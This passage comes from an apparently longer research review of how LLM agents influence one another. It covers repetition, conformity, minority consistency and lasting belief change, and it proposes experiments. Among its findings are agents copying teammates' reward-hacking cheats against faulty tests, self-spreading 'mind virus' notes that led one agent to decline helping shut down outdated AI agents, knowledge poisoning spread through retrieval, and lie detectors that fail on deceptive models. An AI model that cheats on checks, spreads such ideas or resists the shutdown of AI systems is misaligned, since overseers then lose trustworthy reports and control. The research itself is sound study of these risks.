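Repeated text influences some models. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) showed models two conflicting tables, one from a government source and one from a social-media source. Showing the social-media table twice shifted every model's preference towards it, by an average of 30 points, although no new source had confirmed it. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) found that Gemma 3 4B rated repeated statements as truer than new ones by about one point, while repetition had no significant effect on GPT-5-nano's ratings.

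More repetition doesn't always mean more influence. Six identical lines with no speaker were less persuasive than one. Hu and Qu suggest this is because a single line looks like a concise cue, while many identical lines start to look like tampering. Six paraphrases made models give up 65.9 per cent of their right answers, almost the same as six identical lines, so exact wording was not essential.

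### Answers that change without any influence

Agents sometimes change their answers when nobody has tried to persuade them. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu et al., 2026) measured how often this happens. Five copies of GPT-4o answered multiple-choice questions separately, and the researchers selected 1,040 questions on which the copies disagreed. Each copy then answered again in three versions of a second round, each starting from that copy's first answer.

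| What the agent saw before answering again | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing from the other agents | 37.0% |
| The other four agents' answers | 46.9% |
| Their answers and reasoning | 50.6% |

An agent might change its answer in the other two versions without being influenced, so Hao and colleagues looked for influence only among the answers that stayed the same in the solo version, where the agent reconsidered alone. In 29.3 per cent of those cases, the agent switched to another agent's answer after seeing what the others had chosen.

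The solo rate was high partly because these were questions on which the copies disagreed. It ranged from 12 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 74 per cent for Qwen3-Plus. The wording of the request also matters. On another set of questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8 per cent of its answers when asked to answer again and 16.7 per cent when asked to reconsider.

In a further test, Hao and colleagues controlled how many of the other four agents gave the right answer. GPT-4o answered correctly 5.6 per cent of the time when none was right, 14.0 per cent when one was and 61.2 per cent when two were. A lone correct agent therefore had a small effect after answering once, before it could show any consistency. To show that consistency matters, researchers would have to find a larger effect than a single answer and its repetition can produce.

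### Confidence, argument and reputation

Some evidence suggests that confident agents are more persuasive. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), two models debated questions about cause and effect, and each was more likely to change its answer when its opponent was more confident. But the more confident opponent may also have had the better argument.

Hao and colleagues separated the two by keeping the wrong answer the same and changing what one other agent wrote to support it. The table shows how often each model adopted that answer.

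| What the other agent wrote | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| The answer and a claim that it was correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| The answer and generic text that didn't solve the question | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| The answer and plausible but wrong reasoning | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

Claiming to be correct made almost no difference to GPT-4o, but it made Qwen3-Plus more likely to adopt the answer. The version with wrong reasoning about the specific question was the most persuasive for all three models. The researchers chose cases in which GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead, so the percentages are not typical of ordinary discussion. The messages with reasoning were also longer, which may have made them more persuasive.

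Batra, Thukral and colleagues (*Who Convinced Whom?*, 2026) also compared discussion with a solo version, using three small open models. They removed either the reasoning or the final answer from the other agents' messages and measured the odds that a model would prefer the other agents' answer to its own previous one. For Qwen3.5-9B, seeing only the answers multiplied those odds by about 1.8, and seeing only the reasoning by about 3.7. A fixed-position agent that writes a new justification every round, as in Berjawi and colleagues' study, may therefore get much of its influence from its arguments.

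The models often changed their answers before writing any reasoning. Batra and colleagues made agents answer immediately after reading the messages. Among the answers that Qwen3.5-9B eventually changed in discussion, 65.4 per cent had already changed at that point, compared with 22.3 per cent in the solo version. The other two models showed smaller gaps in the same direction. If agents do something like validation, much of it must happen while the model processes the messages, not in the reasoning it writes afterwards.

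Although a claim can be persuasive without a speaker, models seem to take the speaker into account when there is one. When the researchers relabelled another agent's message as the model's own earlier response, the odds of the model choosing the answer in that message rose by a factor of 2.1 to 3.7. Moving the message to a different place had almost no effect.

The speaker's track record matters too. Batra and colleagues described the other agent as having either a strong or a poor record on similar questions. The strong record multiplied the odds of accepting its answer by 1.8 for Qwen, 2.4 for Llama and 6.7 for Gemma. Calling the agent a tenured professor instead of a member of the public had a much smaller effect in all three models. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) also found that models followed the same source more often when they read that it had been more accurate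 in the past.

In those experiments the researchers stated the record outright, but an agent in a group would have to work out a minority's consistency from the transcript, and small models may not be good at that. *Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) showed models five earlier rounds in which one agent was always right and another always wrong, then reversed the two agents' reliability on a new question. A model that had learned whom to trust should have done much worse after the reversal, but the score of one trained version of Qwen 2.5-3B on mathematics questions fell only from 86.5 to 81.1 per cent.

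The models mostly relied on the current messages instead of the agents' histories. Untrained models did better when they had to write a profile of each agent from its history before seeing the new question. Models may therefore be able to use an agent's history but often fail to unless something prompts them.

A record of being right is different from consistency, since an agent that gives the same wrong answer every time is consistent. Weng and colleagues varied whether the other agents had been right in earlier rounds, and *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* (2025) varied how much a model trusted them. Neither tested how steadily those agents held a position.

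### Experiments that come close

No published experiment appears to vary the consistency of a minority of agents while keeping its size and the number of times it makes its claim the same. For example, *Network Topology Does Not Matter* varied the share of stubborn agents but not how stubborn they were.

The closest result comes from *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), which studied agents' influence on people. One measure of that influence fell by 22.9 per cent when a weaker model ran the agents. The paper attributes the fall to the weaker model's inability to keep its expressions consistent from round to round. That may be right, but a weaker model differs in many other ways too.

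*Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026) measured stubbornness in a game where agents in a network tried to agree on a colour. A move counted as stubborn if the agent chose a different colour from most of its neighbours. GPT-5.6 Sol made far fewer stubborn moves than the other models and earned the highest payoff. But the researchers didn't control how stubborn the agents were, and their measure is not quite the same as consistency, because an agent that switched colours every round just to differ from its neighbours would count as stubborn.

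In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026), one agent was told to oppose whatever the other wrote. This lowered Qwen3.8-27B's endorsement of its earlier position from 6.76 to 5.54, while ordinary debate lowered it only to 6.26. The probability it gave to its chosen answer fell by only 2.5 percentage points. The opposition affected the model's stated support more than its answer, whereas Huang and colleagues found more change in private answers than in messages.

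The two studies used different kinds of persistence. Huang and colleagues' agents always argued for the same answer, but this opponent was consistent only in disagreeing. It never offered a stable position for the other agent to adopt, because its instructions would have required it to argue against its own view if the other agent had accepted that view.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

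A better experiment would vary the size and consistency of the source independently. Suppose ten agents discuss which planet has the shortest day, and only one of them, which starts with the right answer, Jupiter, can change its answer. In the minority condition, the source is three agents that argue for Saturn, while the other six defend Jupiter. In the majority condition, seven argue for Saturn and two defend Jupiter.

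Each condition has only one target, and the minority can't exceed four, so it can't become a majority as it did in Huang and colleagues' groups.

The source would follow one of three patterns over 12 rounds:

| Pattern | Rounds arguing for Saturn | What the source does in the other rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 12 | (no other rounds) |
| Contradictory | 8 | Argues for Jupiter |
| Partly silent | 8 | Takes no side |

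The contradictory and partly silent sources argue for Saturn equally often, so the amount of repetition can't explain a difference between them. Comparing the partly silent source with the consistent one shows the effect of four more repetitions. The arguments should be equally good and the wording equally confident in every condition, and the free agent's context should include all 12 rounds.

The contradictory source still adds four rounds of support for Jupiter, which could persuade the free agent no matter who provides it. Researchers could avoid this problem by changing only the names on the messages. Suppose three agents take turns arguing for Jupiter while the other two argue for Saturn, so that each agent contradicts itself over time. The researchers could relabel the same messages so that two agents always argue for Saturn and the third always argues for Jupiter.

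Relabelling the senders would leave every argument in the same place, provided that no message refers to what its sender wrote earlier. If the free agent then moved further towards Saturn, it would have to be responding to who wrote what. This would be strong evidence for consistency, because relabelling would also reduce the number of agents who ever argue for Saturn from three to two.

After each round, the researchers would record the free agent's public answer, then ask for its private answer and its answer to a related question the source had not mentioned. Planets are a poor subject for the related question, so some groups should discuss opinions instead, such as whether to ban slug pellets, with weedkiller as the related issue. The experiment also needs a solo version, like Hao and colleagues', and a version in which the claims have no speaker, as in Hu and Qu's study.

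| Account | If a minority contradicts itself | Private answer | Related question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversion theory | It loses most of its influence, even with equal repetition | The minority has more effect than the majority | Only the minority has much effect |
| Social impact theory | It loses influence in the same proportion as a majority would | No clear prediction | No clear prediction |
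| Objective-consensus approach | It has little influence to lose | The majority has more effect | The majority has more effect |
| Source-context-elaboration model | No separate prediction | The majority has more effect if the agent thinks little, and the minority if it thinks a moderate amount | No separate prediction |
| Leniency contract | No separate prediction | The minority has little effect | A minority from the agent's own group has an effect |
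| Repetition alone | Relabelling the messages makes no difference | The majority has more effect because it makes more claims | Little effect from either |

Some of these entries are inferences, since most of the theories say little about inconsistency and all but the last are about people. The results would support conversion theory only if the minority both affects private answers and related questions more than the majority does and loses that advantage when it contradicts itself. If self-contradiction reduced a majority's private influence just as much, consistency would matter, but no more for minorities than for majorities.

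With only one free agent in each group, the experiment would need many questions. If about 40 per cent of private answers changed and each condition used 143 questions, as many as Huang and colleagues had, two conditions would have to differ by about 16 percentage points for researchers to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Using the same questions in every condition would help them detect smaller differences. They should also analyse each model separately, because an average could hide that one model responds to consistency and another only to repetition.

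## Is a changed private answer a change of mind, and does it last?

Even a well-controlled experiment of that kind would record only an agent's private answers. Conversion also requires the change to last after the minority has gone, as the new definition of drugs did for ten days in Tafani's studies, and to spread to related questions. Researchers have tested some of these effects in language models, but mostly with sources of influence other than a persistent minority.

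### Asking the same agent again

Huang and colleagues studied discussions that included fixed-position agents, and they use "private belief" to mean the answer an agent gives from its current context. An agent that privately answers "Muriel Spark" might therefore only be summarising the discussion or staying consistent with its own earlier messages, which were marked "You" in its context.

To check both explanations, Huang and colleagues asked the agents again at the same points in the saved logs, using three new prompts. In the first, they asked for the answer "you yourself believe is correct" and allowed the agent to disagree with the discussion. In the second, they kept that instruction but labeled the agent's messages with an agent number instead of "You", so it couldn't tell which were its own. In the third, they asked which answer the group had reached. The table shows the results after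 the final round for groups with three fixed-position agents.

| Question | Agents giving the false answer | Originally false answers that stayed false |
|---|---|---|
| Original question | 58.8% | (baseline) |
| Own view | 53.1% | 86.4% |
| Own view, own messages made anonymous | 53.9% | 86.4% |
| Group's conclusion | 61.5% | 89.6% |

When Huang and colleagues asked the agents for their own view, only 9.1 per cent of the false answers changed back to the true one, so most agents had not simply been summarising. The agents could also distinguish their own view from the group's choice, since 13.7 per cent of those that said the group had chosen the false answer gave the true one as their own view.

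Making the messages anonymous had no effect, although Batra and colleagues found that models favour an answer labelled as their own. The ordinary agents had seldom endorsed the false answer in their messages, so they may have had few earlier endorsements to stay consistent with.

Models again differed in ways the averages don't show. Asking for the agent's own view reduced false answers from 69.8 to 54.8 per cent for Gemma 4, but only from 74.0 to 71.2 per cent for gpt-oss-120b. Some of the Gemma agents that appeared to have converted were probably reporting what was said in the discussion rather than their own view.

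All these versions left the discussion in the agent's context. The model's weights hadn't changed, so deleting the discussion should bring back much the same answers as at the start. Asking for the agent's own view shows how the model answers with the discussion in context, but not that the model itself has changed.

Another way to check for a change of mind is to ask related questions. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in language models, acknowledges disagreement about whether models have beliefs and uses consistent answers across related questions as a practical test. Larger models pass it more often. By this standard, an agent that believes Muriel Spark wrote *The Kraken Wakes* should also say that its author was a woman. Huang and colleagues didn't ask such questions.

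Ju, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Flooding Spread of Manipulated Knowledge in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Communities*, made a simpler check by rewording the question. They put one agent with an implanted false fact in a group of five. After three rounds, ordinary agents running on Gemma 7B gave the false answer 50.9 per cent of the time to the original question, but only 28.7 per cent of the time to the reworded one. On a second set of facts, rewording made little difference to any of the three models tested. At least some of the changed answers therefore depended on the question's wording, whereas Ruth's change of mind carried over from slug pellets to weedkiller.

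### A premise that nobody mentions

In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) looked at the model's internal activity instead of asking it more questions. They used facts that take two steps to work out, such as the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is. To answer "Madrid", a model first has to work out that the church is in Spain, but nobody in the discussion mentions Spain.

The agent first completes a statement about the location of the Sagrada Familia alone. Three scripted agents then all say that the answer is Rome, and the agent completes the statement again. If it now says "Rome", it may have come to place the Sagrada Familia in Italy, or it may still internally represent the building as being in Spain while giving the others' answer.

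From a set of 45,595 facts, Ni and Zou used only the 3 to 9 per cent for which the model could correctly give both steps and the final answer. They also dropped any that the agent got wrong when it first answered alone.

A language model processes text in layers. At each position in the text, a layer holds a long list of numbers, which the next layer updates. Only the final layer's numbers directly determine the next word. The simplest way to interpret an earlier layer, called the logit lens, is to treat its numbers as if they were the final ones. This often gives nonsense, because different layers can represent the same thing in different ways.

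Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed a better method, the Jacobian lens. They measured how small changes in an earlier layer affect the final layer, both at that point in the text and later on, and averaged the results over a thousand passages. The average gives a way of converting the earlier layer's numbers into scores for words:

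lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(Jh))

Here h is the list of numbers in the earlier layer, J is the average effect of that layer on the final one, and W converts the final layer's numbers into a score for every word in the model's vocabulary. The other two functions only rescale the numbers. The result is a ranked list of words that the model's internal state tends to make it say, now or later.

If "Spain" ranks highly while the model is about to write "Rome", the model represents Spain without saying it. Anthropic's summary of the research gives a similar example about its model, Claude. Once "France" is active in this form, Claude can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent.

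Ni and Zou counted the unstated premise as present if it ranked among the top 100 of at least 128,000 words and parts of words. They then subtracted the rate at which an unrelated place appeared. A score of zero means that the premise appeared no more often than the unrelated place, and a score of one would mean that the premise always appeared and the unrelated place never did. They also repeated the experiment with the agent's first answer hidden, so that the agent couldn't work back from "Madrid" to "Spain".

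| Model | Yielded, first answer visible | Score for original premise after yielding | Yielded, first answer hidden | Score for original premise after yielding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

In three of the four models, agents that gave in to the majority still represented their original premise much more often than an unrelated one. Llama showed almost no sign of this until Ni and Zou hid its first answer. The logit lens detected little of this in any model, with scores of 0.06 or less when the first answer was visible.

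The premise was not very prominent, though. When the premise had to rank among the top ten words instead of the top hundred, the score fell to 0.12 for Qwen3.5-4B and to zero for the others. The Qwen3.5-4B figure of 0.85 also comes from only 54 agents, because so few gave in.

The Sagrada Familia example is clear but not typical, because only 14 agents gave in on a question about a capital. Most of the others gave in on questions such as which country someone was born in, where the unstated premise was the city of birth.

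### Representing Spain and believing in Spain

Ni and Zou call these agents "silent dissenters", but specify that the dissent is "a represented premise, not a belief". The question names the Sagrada Familia, and a model may work out "Spain" from that name regardless of the answer it is about to give. The premise still appeared when the first answer was hidden, which supports this explanation because the agent had no earlier answer to infer it from.

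The agents that gave in also represented the premise behind the majority's answer, with scores of 0.40 for Qwen3.5-4B, 0.21 for Gemma and 0.16 for Qwen3.6-27B. They may just have associated that premise with the answer they had just read. If both Spain and Italy show up in the model's internal activity, we can't tell from their presence which one the model accepts.

A low score is just as hard to interpret. In a separate test, a coordinator told the agents to give a certain answer regardless of what they believed. The score for the original premise was 0.25 for Qwen3.5-4B and at most 0.04 for the other models. The order gave the agents no reason to change their minds about geography, so they probably scored low because they didn't need to work out the answer. Llama's low score when it gave in to the majority may have a similar explanation.

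A model can also represent something without using it, as *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) warns about readings from the Jacobian lens. Ni and Zou tested this in agents that had given in, by pushing their internal activity towards the original premise.

In Qwen3.5-4B, this made the original answer the most likely one in 41 per cent of cases, compared with 8 per cent when they pushed towards an unrelated place. The figures for Qwen3.6-27B were 19 and 9 per cent. In Gemma and Llama, the push had no more effect than one towards an unrelated place. Ni and Zou conclude that the Qwen agents look like Kelman's compliers. However, they chose the strength of the push after seeing which strength worked best, and a model that can get from Spain to Madrid with help wasn't necessarily keeping Madrid as its real answer.

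*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason for caution. The researchers found a pattern in the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B that distinguished true answers from false ones. They then gave the model a pre-written conversation in which it appeared to make strange claims about chakras. By the end, the pattern had reversed for questions about chakras, so that false answers looked true. The model's accuracy on those questions fell from 77.8 per cent to zero, but it still answered 95 per cent of general science questions correctly.

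Lampinen and colleagues think the model was playing a role here rather than deeply changing its mind on one subject. When they gave it an argument between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the pattern switched back and forth depending on which copy was speaking. They also found much weaker changes after stories that were clearly fiction. An agent whose internal activity moves towards a minority's answer might likewise be playing the part the conversation suggests.

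*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested lie detectors on 13 models trained to say the opposite of what they apparently believed. The detectors based on internal activity performed much worse on these models than on models that were only told to lie. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

Another problem with applying Ni and Zou's results to minority influence is that the source of influence was always a unanimous majority. The results agree with what conversion theory says about people who give in to a majority, but they don't test its more distinctive claim about minorities.

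The agents that refused to give in are a better guide to what such a test might find. In Qwen3.5-4B, they scored 0.16 for the premise behind the wrong answer when a majority of three agents had asserted that answer, compared with 0.02 when one agent had only mentioned it. This looks a little like latent influence, but it came from a majority, and the two conditions differed in both the number of agents and whether they asserted the answer. The other models showed little or no such difference.

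A matching test could keep the three agents that say "Rome" and add six that say "Madrid". If conversion theory applies to models, the agent should keep saying "Madrid", but "Italy" should become more prominent in its internal activity than when only the three "Rome" agents are present. The objective-consensus approach predicts the opposite. "Spain" would be a less useful measure, because six agents saying "Madrid" would make it more prominent anyway.

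### Influence that survives in storage

If an agent's weights are fixed, its changed answer can outlast a discussion only if the software keeps the conversation in the agent's context, or stores parts of it and retrieves them later. Otherwise, somebody has to change the weights by training the model on the transcript.

To test storage, Ju and colleagues edited one agent's weights so that it would give a false answer, for example that the baseball player Kenny Lofton played football, and trained it to argue persuasively. After the discussion, altered agents gave the false answers 62 to 80 per cent of the time on this set of facts, so they were not quite fixed-position agents.

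Ju and colleagues note that the other agents are no longer affected once they leave the chat. But many systems save old conversations in a database and search it when a new question comes in. When the researchers did this, ordinary agents outside the chat gave the false answer 27 to 51 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the number of old messages retrieved. Without those messages, the same models gave it at most 1.5 per cent of the time. These were small models from 2024, so the exact rates may not apply to current ones.

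This persistence differs from what Tafani found in people, who did not need the minority's argument repeated to them ten days later. These agents reread the old messages just before answering.

Agents can also write their own notes. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that prompt agents who adopt them to spread them. In one experiment, two agents exchanged messages, then the software erased the conversation and kept only the files they had written. If the second agent's files contained the idea and encouraged spreading it, that agent went on to meet new agents, in chains of up to ten meetings.

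To check whether the idea had survived, Papadopoulos and colleagues let the agents read their files and then asked questions related to the idea. One agent's notes included an appeal to treat AI minds as having worth. When a user asked for tips on shutting down some outdated AI agents, it replied that it wasn't the right mind to advise on this. The user asked after the original conversation was gone and didn't ask for the agent's opinion of the notes, so this is fairly close to a delayed, indirect measure of influence.

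However, the researchers used an automated search to find messages that spread well, and these often included instructions to save the idea and pass it on. An ordinary stubborn agent might have much less lasting effect. The ideas also tended to change as agents put them in their own words. A claim about American dominance ended up being about the Linux computers the agents ran on. The search sometimes got around this by finding messages with instructions to copy them exactly. A brief warning in an agent's instructions made the agent almost immune to these messages.

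No study appears to have tested whether a minority's influence lasts when a model is later trained on transcripts of the discussion. That would be the closest equivalent to a lasting change in a person, because the model could give the new answer without the discussion, or notes about it, in its context. Earlier research has found that models trained to cheat on some tasks go on to cheat on others, so training can affect behavior well beyond the tasks it covers. But those models didn't learn to cheat from a minority in a discussion.

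Researchers could train one copy of a model on discussions with fixed-position agents and another on discussions without them, then ask both copies the same questions in an empty context. They could train a third copy on the same number of false statements without any discussion. If the third copy changed as much as the first, the effect would come from repetition and not from anything specific to minority influence.

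### Cheating on the next problem

What an agent has already written can affect what it does next in the same conversation. In Ni and Zou's experiment, Qwen3.5-4B gave in 8 per cent of the time when it could see its first answer and 89 per cent of the time when it couldn't, so its apparent firmness depended largely on rereading its own words. Once an agent has written down a new answer, that answer might last for the same reason.

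Huang and colleagues' results don't show whether influence lasts after its source stops arguing. In 87.7 per cent of the cases where an agent gave the false answer after a round, it had already given that answer before the round. But the fixed-position agents kept arguing until the end. If they had stopped after round 8, their messages would have left the others' five-round context by round 14, and any remaining influence could only have come through the ordinary agents.

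Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether an influence carries over to a new task. In 17 experiments, 20,111 agents worked on programming problems, which usually came with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. Agents were told not to write code just to get past the test, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Some wrote such code anyway, which counted as cheating.

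When they worked alone, 7 per cent of agents cheated. In teams, agents could open a record that showed their teammates' code and whether an automatic check had accepted it. Of those that saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

Vaid then gave agents a second problem with an empty record.

| What carried over from the first problem | Cheated after seeing an accepted cheat | Cheated after an empty record |
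|---|---|---|
| The whole conversation | 70% | 32% |
| Only the first agent's notes, given to a new agent | 39% | 32% |

The influence therefore extended to a problem on which no teammate had cheated, but it largely disappeared once the conversation was gone. Most of the agents had probably cheated on the first problem themselves, so even within the conversation they may have been following their own example as much as their teammate's.

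In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread between neighbours on the first problem, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second. No code in those networks was labelled "accepted", so agents may have had less reason to think that cheating was allowed.

Seeing one accepted cheat raised cheating by GPT-4.1 agents from 9 to 86 per cent, and seeing three raised it only to 94 per cent, so a single exposure was enough to change what agents did. This doesn't test the effect of consistency, because agents can't tell from one piece of code whether its author has kept to a position over time. The networks did include an agent that cheated in every round, but Vaid didn't compare it with one that cheated only sometimes.

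The "accepted" label also mattered, whoever had written the code. When the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent. Even with no teammates, 30 of 68 agents cheated after reading that the system accepts any code that passes the visible tests. This looks more like a response to an authority's permission than to a minority. Agents could also learn a working method from the cheat, which may be why most of them copied it even when the record labelled it "rejected".

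It made almost no difference whether the cheating agent defended its approach in the team chat, where 53 of 84 agents cheated, or said nothing, where 54 of 84 did. A warning from an honest agent reduced the number to 18. Models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

Vaid measured the agents' behavior but didn't ask them privately whether they thought cheating was right. To test consistency, one could remove the labels and compare a teammate that cheats on every problem with one that cheats the same number of times but openly follows the rule on other problems. The agents would then need to answer a private question about the rule and face a new problem after the teammate had left.
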